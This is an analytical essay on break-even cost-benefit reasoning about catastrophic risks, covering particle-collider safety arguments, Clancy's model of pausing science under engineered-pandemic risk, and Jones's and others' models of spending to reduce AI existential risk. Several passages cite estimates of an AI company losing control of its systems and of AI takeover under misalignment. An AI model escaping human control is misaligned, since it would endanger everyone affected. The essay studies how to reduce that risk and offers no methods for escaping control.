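Some officials preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes. A break-even analyst would also reject the test because it ignores what the activity is worth.

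### Parson's objections and the break-even form

Parson accepts that all four risks deserve more attention, but he thinks Posner's common framework is too rough to show what to do about them. He also complains that Posner applies it unevenly, counting as "catastrophes" events that range from a 20% fall in economic output to the destruction of the Earth, and abandoning the framework when he recommends policies on climate and bioterrorism. This criticism of uneven use applies to Posner's book, and a more consistent analyst could avoid it.

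Parson's point about total and marginal effects applies more generally. If 1% more spending always lowers the probability by a%, spending is best when C/L equals a times the remaining probability, so Posner's comparison is exact only when a is 1. A break-even analysis has a similar weakness unless the analyst tests each addition separately, as with the air marshals. For the smaller asteroid, an extra $40,000 of mapping would have to remove only 1 part in 300,000 of the risk to break even.

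Parson's other two objections also weaken the break-even form. First, the inputs are so easy to change that an analyst can defend either verdict on the collider. Second, the choice depends on what people think of the pursuit of knowledge, which some consider one of humanity's noblest aims and others consider reckless. Parson doubts that adding up what individuals would pay can settle this disagreement. He has no such objection for asteroids, where the only question is how to buy safety at a reasonable cost.

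### Can an argument establish so small a probability?

Parson also found a slip in Posner's arithmetic. The implied probability of abrupt climate change should have been 1 in 39,000, but the book gives 1 in 388,000. Such mistakes matter most when the probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The full probability is

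P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw optimistic, because one study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

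The CERN group's calculation for RHIC took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The table shows how unlikely disaster must then be, if the argument is flawed, for the ten-year risk to stay below each threshold:

| Threshold | Over ten years | Highest acceptable chance of disaster if the argument is flawed |
|---|---|---|
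| Break-even, Posner's $600 trillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Break-even, $10 million per living person | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 150,000 |
| Kent's limit, without future lives | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 300 billion |

Someone could reasonably accept the top row, because a disaster would also require several separate claims to be true that physicists think are false. Accepting the bottom row requires more confidence than any single argument can provide. Years of safe operation don't provide that confidence either, since a collider with a 1 in 5 million annual risk would almost certainly have the same record.

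The safety argument for RHIC had a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument for safety can therefore have a true conclusion, though nobody could have relied on that in advance.

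The best safeguard against a flawed argument is to have several independent ones. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1 million. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. The study argues that any black holes would decay at once, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have consumed stars that astronomers can still see. But Kent warns that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strangelets share some assumptions, so one mistake could undermine both.

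Critics of this reasoning say it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two tiny chances cancel. The chances don't cancel for the collider, because physicists can describe how running it might cause a disaster but know of no comparable way that leaving it off would.

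## Scientific research and engineered pandemics

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, applies break-even analysis to science as a whole rather than to a single project like the Brookhaven collider. Research makes people richer and healthier, but it may also help someone engineer a pathogen that kills millions. Clancy calculates how deadly that danger would have to be for the world to gain from pausing science for a year. He then compares the answer with explicit forecasts, which Posner did not have for the collider.

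### What a year without science would cost

Clancy supposes that biology will advance far enough for small groups, or even individuals, to cause mass death. He calls the period that follows the "time of perils", when everyone faces an extra probability d of dying in a biological catastrophe each year. A year-long pause in science would delay this period by a year, though not prevent it, and would lose a year's discoveries.

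The quantity d is a death rate, not the probability of a catastrophe. A 1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity gives a d of 0.1%, and so does a 10% annual chance of one that kills a hundredth.

Clancy first works through a simple case. A child is born just as the time of perils begins and later has a child of their own. If U is the value of a lifetime, an extra year of danger costs the family 2dU, because if the first child dies, the grandchild is never born. Discoveries take decades to affect ordinary lives, so only the grandchild benefits from the extra year of science. Clancy estimates that it raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The costs and benefits are equal when

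2dU = (0.125% + 0.261%)U

which gives a break-even d of about 0.19% a year. He doubts that either gain is wrong by much more than a factor of two, so he puts the break-even value between 0.1% and 0.4%.

The full model adds up the welfare of everyone alive now and in the future. Clancy solves for d and assumes the rest:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Start of the time of perils | In 15 years |
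| Delay before a discovery benefits the average person | 74 years |
| Effect of the pause on income | One year's growth from technology falls from 1% to 0.75% |
| Share of gains in life expectancy due to science | 56% |
| Annual chance that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide | 2% |

The 74 years consist of 20 years for a discovery to become a technology in rich countries and 54 for the technology to spread to the rest of the world. An engineered virus would spread in weeks or months, so the harm from science can arrive long before the benefits.

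The 2% annual probability covers events, such as the arrival of transformative AI, after which Clancy does not try to predict the effects of science. It works like a discount rate. The chance that no such event happens within 74 years is only 22%, so benefits that far off count for less than a quarter of their full value.

With these assumptions, science breaks even at a d of about 0.16% a year (0.1545% in his detailed results). That is equivalent to a disaster that kills half of humanity about every 320 years. At today's population, it means about 13 million extra deaths a year, somewhat more than the 10 million The Economist attributed to covid-19 in 2021.

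### Two groups of forecasters on the same side of the line

Clancy takes his benchmark from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The rest were mostly specialists in particular dangers, including 14 in biosecurity. They gave these median probabilities that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period:

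| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The forecasts are cumulative probabilities of an event, so Clancy converts them into annual death rates. He raises the probabilities slightly to allow for the chance that AI or another disaster transforms the world first. He then finds a jump in risk around 2037 or 2038 that roughly fits the forecasts. Finally, he assumes that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that worse ones short of extinction kill 20%.

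By the superforecasters' estimates, the annual risk of dying in an engineered pandemic rises from 0.0020% to 0.0041% when the time of perils begins, so d is 0.0021%. By the experts' estimates, it rises from 0.0075% to 0.0460%, so d is 0.0385%. The break-even value of d is about 75 times the superforecasters' figure and about 4 times the experts'.

The two groups' forecasts therefore differ by a factor of 18, but science passes the test with either one. If the death rate is the only concern, someone deciding whether to support faster science does not have to settle whose forecast is right. This is useful because four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

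The danger still reduces the value of science. Clancy estimates that, without a time of perils, a dollar spent on science does 331 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The multiple falls to 326 with the superforecasters' value of d and to 239 with the experts'.

The experts' d is below the break-even value by a factor of four, which is not a large margin given how many assumptions the conversion required. But some errors would still leave d below break-even. If the worse pandemics killed 50% of humanity on average instead of 20%, the experts' d would rise to about 0.05%, a third of the break-even value.

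### Extinction changes the answer

About 60% of the experts' d comes from pandemics that kill everyone. In the calculation so far, Clancy counts those deaths like any others, as if they didn't affect humanity's future. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, including those who would live after the changes that his 2% represents.

To include that loss, he takes each group's extinction risk as given and solves for a different unknown, the value of the future beyond the present era. He measures it in years of present world welfare, where one year is the welfare of everyone alive today for a year. Science breaks even at these values:

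| Group | Annual extinction risk in the time of perils | Main model | More realistic health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 91,000 years | 19,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 1 in 4,400 | 470 years | 95 years |

The pause is better if the future is worth more than the figure in the table. Someone who values the future at 5,000 years of present welfare should favor the pause if the experts are right and oppose it if the superforecasters are right. The disagreement between the two groups did not matter for the death rate, but here it determines whether the pause is better. It is also much larger, with their estimates of extinction risk differing by a factor of 143.

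The superforecasters' figure also depends on when they were asked. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers worried about spreading dangerous information, so they asked about extinction from engineered pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament. The superforecasters' median for 2100 fell from 0.1% to 0.01% between the two surveys. Using the earlier answer would make the break-even values in their row about a tenth as large.

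If humanity recovers from every pandemic, giving more weight to future people favours science, because the danger begins decades before the benefits and the benefits last for generations. But if a pandemic might end humanity, it favours the pause.

Clancy thinks extinction risk should not dominate science policy. He puts the chance that the experts are right at 1 in 4. He halves that because the dangerous discoveries may already have been made, and halves it again because faster science might make the world safe sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

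Still, even a 6% chance that faster science would raise the extinction risk can matter more than its likely benefits if the loss is large enough, as Farber warned about rare and extreme outcomes. Under the more realistic health assumptions, this chance outweighs the ordinary benefits of science if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. But Clancy also gives a 6% chance that faster science would reduce the extinction risk. He declines to multiply the probabilities by the stakes because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower biological risk as separate goals. That is sensible if there are policies that reduce the risk directly, but it doesn't settle what to do if no such policies exist.

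### The break-even value under other assumptions

In Clancy's main model, a year without science permanently lowers the growth rate of the population, so people who are never born count as a large part of the loss. In the version he prefers, 130 million people are born every year whatever happens to science, and gains in health become smaller over time. This cuts the value of a dollar of science to roughly 60 times that of the cash gift, but the break-even d changes much less:

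| Assumption changed | Break-even d, per year |
|---|---|
| None (main model) | About 0.16% |
| The time of perils begins next year unless science pauses | 0.13% |
| Fixed births and shrinking health gains | About 0.12% |
| Better science also makes the time of perils slightly less deadly | 0.18% |
| A pause can no longer delay the time of perils | None |

Even the lowest of these values is three times the experts' d. The most important row is the last, which covers the case where the necessary knowledge is already in published papers. A pause would then give up the benefits of science without delaying the danger, so science is worth having at any d short of certain death.

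Science may also shorten the time of perils by producing defences. Clancy points to covid-19, which soon became the subject of about 5% of new academic papers. If researchers responded similarly to engineered pandemics, a pause would delay the end of the danger as well as its beginning, which would raise the break-even d.

### Newer forecasts and help from AI

The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025.

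Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with known answers, and accuracy had no clear relation to views on long-term risk. That weakens Clancy's case for trusting the superforecasters. He had argued that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks, and that pessimists about AI were also suspiciously pessimistic about asteroids and volcanoes. Both points are still some evidence for the lower forecasts, but hardly enough to disregard the experts' figure.

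The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

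The 1.5% is much higher than the break-even value of 0.16%, but the two figures measure different things. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000, while the tournament asked about pandemics that kill at least one in 100. At a rate of 1.5% a year, the average epidemic would have to kill about 860 million people for d to reach 0.16%.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates deaths as well as probabilities, though only for attacks by individuals or very small groups. He considers AI that enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan an attack. Without safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his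 work gave a median of 8,000. Dividing expected deaths by the world's population puts his estimates on the same scale as Clancy's:

| Estimate | Expected deaths per year | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|
| Clancy's break-even value | 13 million | 0.16% |
| Tournament, biosecurity experts | 3.1 million | 0.0385% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 170,000 | 0.0021% |
| Righetti, AI assistance, central estimate | 14,000 | 0.0002% |
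| Righetti, AI assistance, upper end | 305,000 | 0.004% |
| Righetti, AI also helps find new viruses, upper end | 984,000 | 0.012% |

Righetti's figures are all far below the break-even value, but they exclude governments and larger groups. He also assumes that an epidemic would probably kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, so his estimates are of little use for judging the risk of extinction.

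The experts' forecast in the 2025 survey rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. If AI multiplies every kind of biological risk by the same factor, the tournament experts' d rises to 0.19%, just above the break-even value, while the superforecasters' d is still only about a fifteenth of that value. This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because the tournament experts may already have allowed for some AI progress, and AI help that enables a novice to copy influenza may do little for someone trying to kill a tenth of humanity.

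A laboratory trial also gives some reason to doubt the multiplier. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks related to building a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

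Even a large increase in risk from AI would not necessarily justify pausing science. Clancy's d should include only danger that a pause would delay, and AI that helps people use published biology is dangerous with or without new discoveries. Safeguards address that problem more directly. In the 2025 survey, experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered it to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and hard to misuse and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

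## Public spending to reduce AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones focuses on transformative AI, which Clancy left out of his calculation. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much the United States should pay to make AI less likely to kill everyone, either through human misuse or through the actions of a superintelligent system. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, so giving up its benefits is not an option. He doubts that AI companies will spend enough on their own, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

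### The value of removing a 1% risk

If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger would arise once in the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the $100,000 over that period gives roughly 6% to 12% of GDP a year, which Jones rounds to 5% to 10%. The calculation counts only people alive now.

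Jones compares AI with covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People cut back so much on work, travel and shopping that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If a 0.3% risk justified that loss, a larger risk from AI should justify spending at least as much. Jones does not rely heavily on this comparison, because the pandemic was short and 4% was not necessarily the right amount. A cost-benefit test would also need to count the deaths that the precautions prevented, but the 0.3% includes only the deaths that occurred despite them.

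### Jones's model

To find the best level of spending, Jones also needs to know how much of the risk money can remove. In his model, a typical person has an income y during a first period of several years and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors have a future worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

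u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c = y − x

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, and β discounts the future. At the best x, the last dollar spent on safety costs as much in lost enjoyment as it gains in survival:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

If s is the share of income spent on safety, Jones can rearrange this as

s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses cautious values: an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 times annual consumption ($10 million divided by about $56,000). The product is 1.8%.

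For a fuller answer he gives δ(x) a definite shape:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk starts at δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. Each dollar removes less risk than the one before, and α determines how quickly these returns diminish. Jones sets α based on ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate. He uses the utility function u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ) with θ = 2, so doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter.

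| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Under these baseline values, spending a whole year's GDP on safety work would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

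Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between the two in only 1.8%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the best level was at least 1% of GDP in 86.5% of the runs.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does not pay for itself. Jones's approximate condition is

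ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. In the baseline it is 0.6, because half of the 1% risk is removable and a life is worth about 120 years' consumption by the time the danger arrives. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The result falls below 1 if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is one-fifth as effective.

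### What 1% of GDP would have to achieve

Jones assumes how effective spending is and solves for the best amount. Break-even analysis can start from the amount instead. Spending 1% of GDP costs $850 per person a year, or $8,500 over ten years. With L at $10 million per living American,

Δp* = $8,500 / $10,000,000 = 0.085%

The programme must therefore lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.085 percentage points over the decade, or about 1 in 1,200. If the risk is 1%, the programme must remove 8.5% of it (r*). Jones also allows for people being ten years older when the danger arrives and discounts the future slightly. These adjustments lower the value of a life to about $6.8 million and raise Δp* to 0.125 points, or 1 in 800.

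Jones's baseline spending would not achieve even the lower figure. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to a tenth of one year's GDP. By his formula, this would remove 6.7% of the half of the risk that spending can eliminate, a reduction of 0.034 percentage points. Each dollar spent would therefore return about 40 cents.

This is hard to reconcile with his recommendation of 15.8%. At that rate, each American would pay about $134,000 over the decade to lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $33,000, and removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

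The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. When Jones calculates what spending achieves, he treats a year's GDP as a tenth of the income in a ten-year period. But he values a life at 180 periods' worth of consumption, when 180 years' worth would be only 18 periods. This makes the benefits look ten times too large relative to the costs. The 1.8% from the simpler formula is likewise a total for the decade, measured against one year's consumption, so it amounts to 0.18% a year. Without the extra factor of T, the left side of the condition for spending nothing is 0.3 in the baseline, so the best amount to spend is zero. By a rough calculation, some spending would be worthwhile in only about 15% of the simulations, compared with 67% in Jones's results.

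His policy conclusion can still be right if the risk is higher than 1%. In the baseline, spending 1% of GDP for ten years removes about 3.3% of the whole risk, so r is 3.3% and

p* = 0.085% / 3.3% ≈ 2.5% over the decade

If the risk is 5%, the best level of spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones assumed a 1% risk to be conservative, while the AI researchers he cites gave a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

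The break-even risk is only as reliable as r, for which Jones has the least support. He takes the value of life from government agencies and his evidence about the risk from a survey of more than 2,500 researchers. For φ and ξ he cites no evidence, and his simulations cover almost every possible value. In slides from August 2025, Jones follows the $100,000 calculation with the note "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" The break-even curve for 1% of GDP shows how much depends on the answer, with φ fixed at 50%:

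| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | Share of all risk that the programme removes (r) | Break-even probability (p*), over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 18% | 0.5% |

### A case that does not depend on future generations

Jones's decision not to count future people matters politically. Longtermists, who focus on the long-term future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many people would never be born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object to basing policy on that argument because many people reject its premise, and because accepting it could require extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule cuts in risk, which voters would not tolerate. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports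 spending much more than governments do now, and that a policy based on it would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a longtermist one.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. Ord's figure for AI multiplies a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

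Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value American lives at $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefits by 7% a year for ten years. A 0.1-point reduction is then worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

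At a cost of $400 billion, and counting only those living Americans, Δp* is 0.077 percentage points over the decade (1 in 1,300), or 4.2% of the assumed risk. In Jones's analysis, spending 1% of GDP breaks even at almost the same reduction despite costing about seven times as much, because he values lives more highly, discounts less and assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

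They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a very large set of worlds that represents everything we are unsure about. The package must prevent a global catastrophe this decade in one of every thousand worlds. They call this a low bar, but by their estimates only about 18 or 19 of every thousand worlds would have a catastrophe to prevent, so the package must prevent about one in 18 of those catastrophes.

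The package is also mostly about pandemics. Of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so the pandemic measures can be justified without Ord's forecasts, whereas there is no similar record of losses for AI. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures' annual cost.

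The AI part therefore needs a separate break-even test. On the same assumptions, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 52,000. That reduction is less than 0.2% of the AI risk implied by Ord's estimate. This seems a modest requirement, but meeting it would not justify Jones's programme, which costs nearly 300 times as much.

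### Evidence on effectiveness

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, is the most detailed recent attempt to estimate what safety work achieves. It models a leading AI company during the 18 months in which its systems progress from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At first the company devotes 50% of its computing power to making its AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Gan takes a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the company has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI.

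Suppose the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Gan calculates the remaining risk for several starting points:

| Assumed risk | Risk with more safety research | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 24 |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
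| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

Gan mainly asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power. Slowing capability research also delays the improved services customers would get once development finishes, so the answer depends on how much of the computing power could then serve them. If they could use more than 63.5% of it, customers alone should give it up, and below that share capability research should contribute too. This threshold is the same for every assumed risk from 5% to 90%, and the total hazard falls by roughly half in each case. The remaining risk and the percentage-point reduction vary with the assumed risk, and a break-even test needs the percentage-point reduction.

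The proportional cut stays about the same when Gan changes the level of risk because he holds the effectiveness of safety research fixed. He set that effectiveness by judgment rather than measurement, so that pausing for a year at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The extra safety research leaves a risk of 43% if the pause would instead lower it to 30%, and 58% if the pause would lower it only to 50%. In another test, safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged. The risk is then 98% without extra safety research and 97% when the company devotes a steady 14.5% of its computing power to safety.

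If Gan's judgment were right and losing control meant death, even the 2.4 points in the last row would be worth $240,000 to each American, 28 times what Jones's programme would cost them. Gan measures the cost to customers with an index, not in dollars, so his results alone do not give a break-even figure.

Other estimates of effectiveness are also judgments. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his most ambitious plan and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. His plans vary in how much institutional support they have, so the difference between these figures does not measure the effect of money alone.

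Spending could also increase the risk. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (factors of ten), a forum post about Jones's work, points out that people in the field often accuse one another of increasing the danger. The commenter worries that suddenly spending $100 billion a year would do net harm. If so, r would be negative, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the programme. Gan's model includes a milder version of this problem, in which safety research also speeds up AI capabilities.

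### Current forecasts of an AI catastrophe

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those answers with the views of an audience at Harvard, whose median was between 40% and 60%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

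Prominent individuals disagree even more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who puts it at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who puts it at 10% to 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the wording of a survey question can change the answers substantially and that the researchers who reply may be unusually optimistic about AI's potential. Some critics consider such forecasts too unreliable to guide policy.

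Jones's baseline requires forecasts with a ten-year limit, which the forecasts in the next table don't have. The table therefore gives r* for spending 1% of GDP for a decade under two assumptions about timing. These values assume that every predicted catastrophe kills everyone, although people could survive disempowerment.

| Forecast | r* if the risk is spread evenly over 100 years | r* if all the risk falls in the next ten years |
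|---|---|---|
| LeCun, below 0.01% | Above 8,500% | Above 850% |
| Survey median, 5% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Survey mean, 16.2% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Bengio, 20% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

On LeCun's estimate, the programme is not worth its cost even if it removes all the risk. For the other estimates, the timing of the danger matters more than the choice of forecaster. Jones's baseline programme removes 3.3% of the risk, which is enough to justify spending 1% of GDP under every estimate except LeCun's if the danger is expected within ten years (last column). If the danger is spread over the century (middle column), 3.3% is not quite enough under any estimate, and the programme would have to be more effective.

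### Current spending on AI safety

In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend on reducing AI risk is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). One percent of US GDP was by then more than $310 billion a year. For comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts total US private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion.

Philanthropy for AI safety is much smaller but growing quickly. The totals in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with more than half of the 2026 total from Coefficient Giving. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

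Companies also pay for safety research, but outsiders know little about how much they spend. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate, based on approximate labels, that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. Publication counts are a poor substitute for spending data. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counts companies' published work but treats every item as equal, which its author considers the method's biggest fault.

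The next table applies Jones's $10 million to about 340 million Americans, so L is $3.4 quadrillion. To find r*, it assumes a risk of 0.1% a year, close to Jones's 1% over ten years:

| Annual spending | Break-even risk reduction (Δp*), per year | Critical risk reduction (r*) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion (expected philanthropy in 2026) | 1 in 1.9 million | 0.05% |
| $100 billion (Jones's slides) | 1 in 34,000 | 3% |
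| 1% of GDP | 1 in 12,000 | 8.5% |

In slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. On these figures, that spending is justified only if it removes at least about 3% of the risk. Current philanthropic spending on safety research needs to remove only 0.05%, so it is probably justified unless the research achieves almost nothing or does harm.

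AI safety spending can pass the test without being the best use of the money. Another commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's (2025) forum post about Jones said that charities can save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the VSL. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones uses the standard that US policymakers already apply, which counts American lives and the next couple of decades. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it gives a donor who values all lives equally no reason to prefer AI safety.

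A good return on $1.8 billion also doesn't show that $100 billion would do as well, because the most promising projects may already have funding. A government could expand in steps. Raising the total from $1.8 billion to $10 billion a year would break even if it lowered the annual risk by about another 1 in 400,000. It would also let researchers show whether they can use that much money well before anyone commits $100 billion.

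## Whether to develop transformative AI at all

Safety spending costs money, but the main loss from banning a technology is the benefits it would have brought. In his spending model, Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI. His earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), examines how large a risk of extinction society should accept in return for much faster growth.

The break-even calculation resembles the one for the Brookhaven collider, where the cost of a shutdown was the lost research. But AI's gains could be so large that adding them up in dollars would mislead, because a tenfold rise in income is not worth ten times as much to someone who is already comfortable. Jones therefore compares total welfare. Let V₀ be the value of the future without AI, V₁ its value if AI works safely, and zero the value of extinction. Developing AI is then worth (1 − p)V₁, which equals V₀ when

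p* = (V₁ − V₀)/V₁

The break-even probability is again C/L, where C is the benefit that a ban gives up and L is the value of everything extinction would destroy, assuming the ban removes all of the risk.

### Jones's cutoff

In Jones's main example, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year, but there is a one-off chance that it kills everyone as soon as society adopts it. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because a VSL of $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year and the average American consumes about $40,000.

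The answer depends mostly on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which Jones here calls γ (θ in his spending model). When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can rise without limit. When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and each doubling halves the remaining distance to it.

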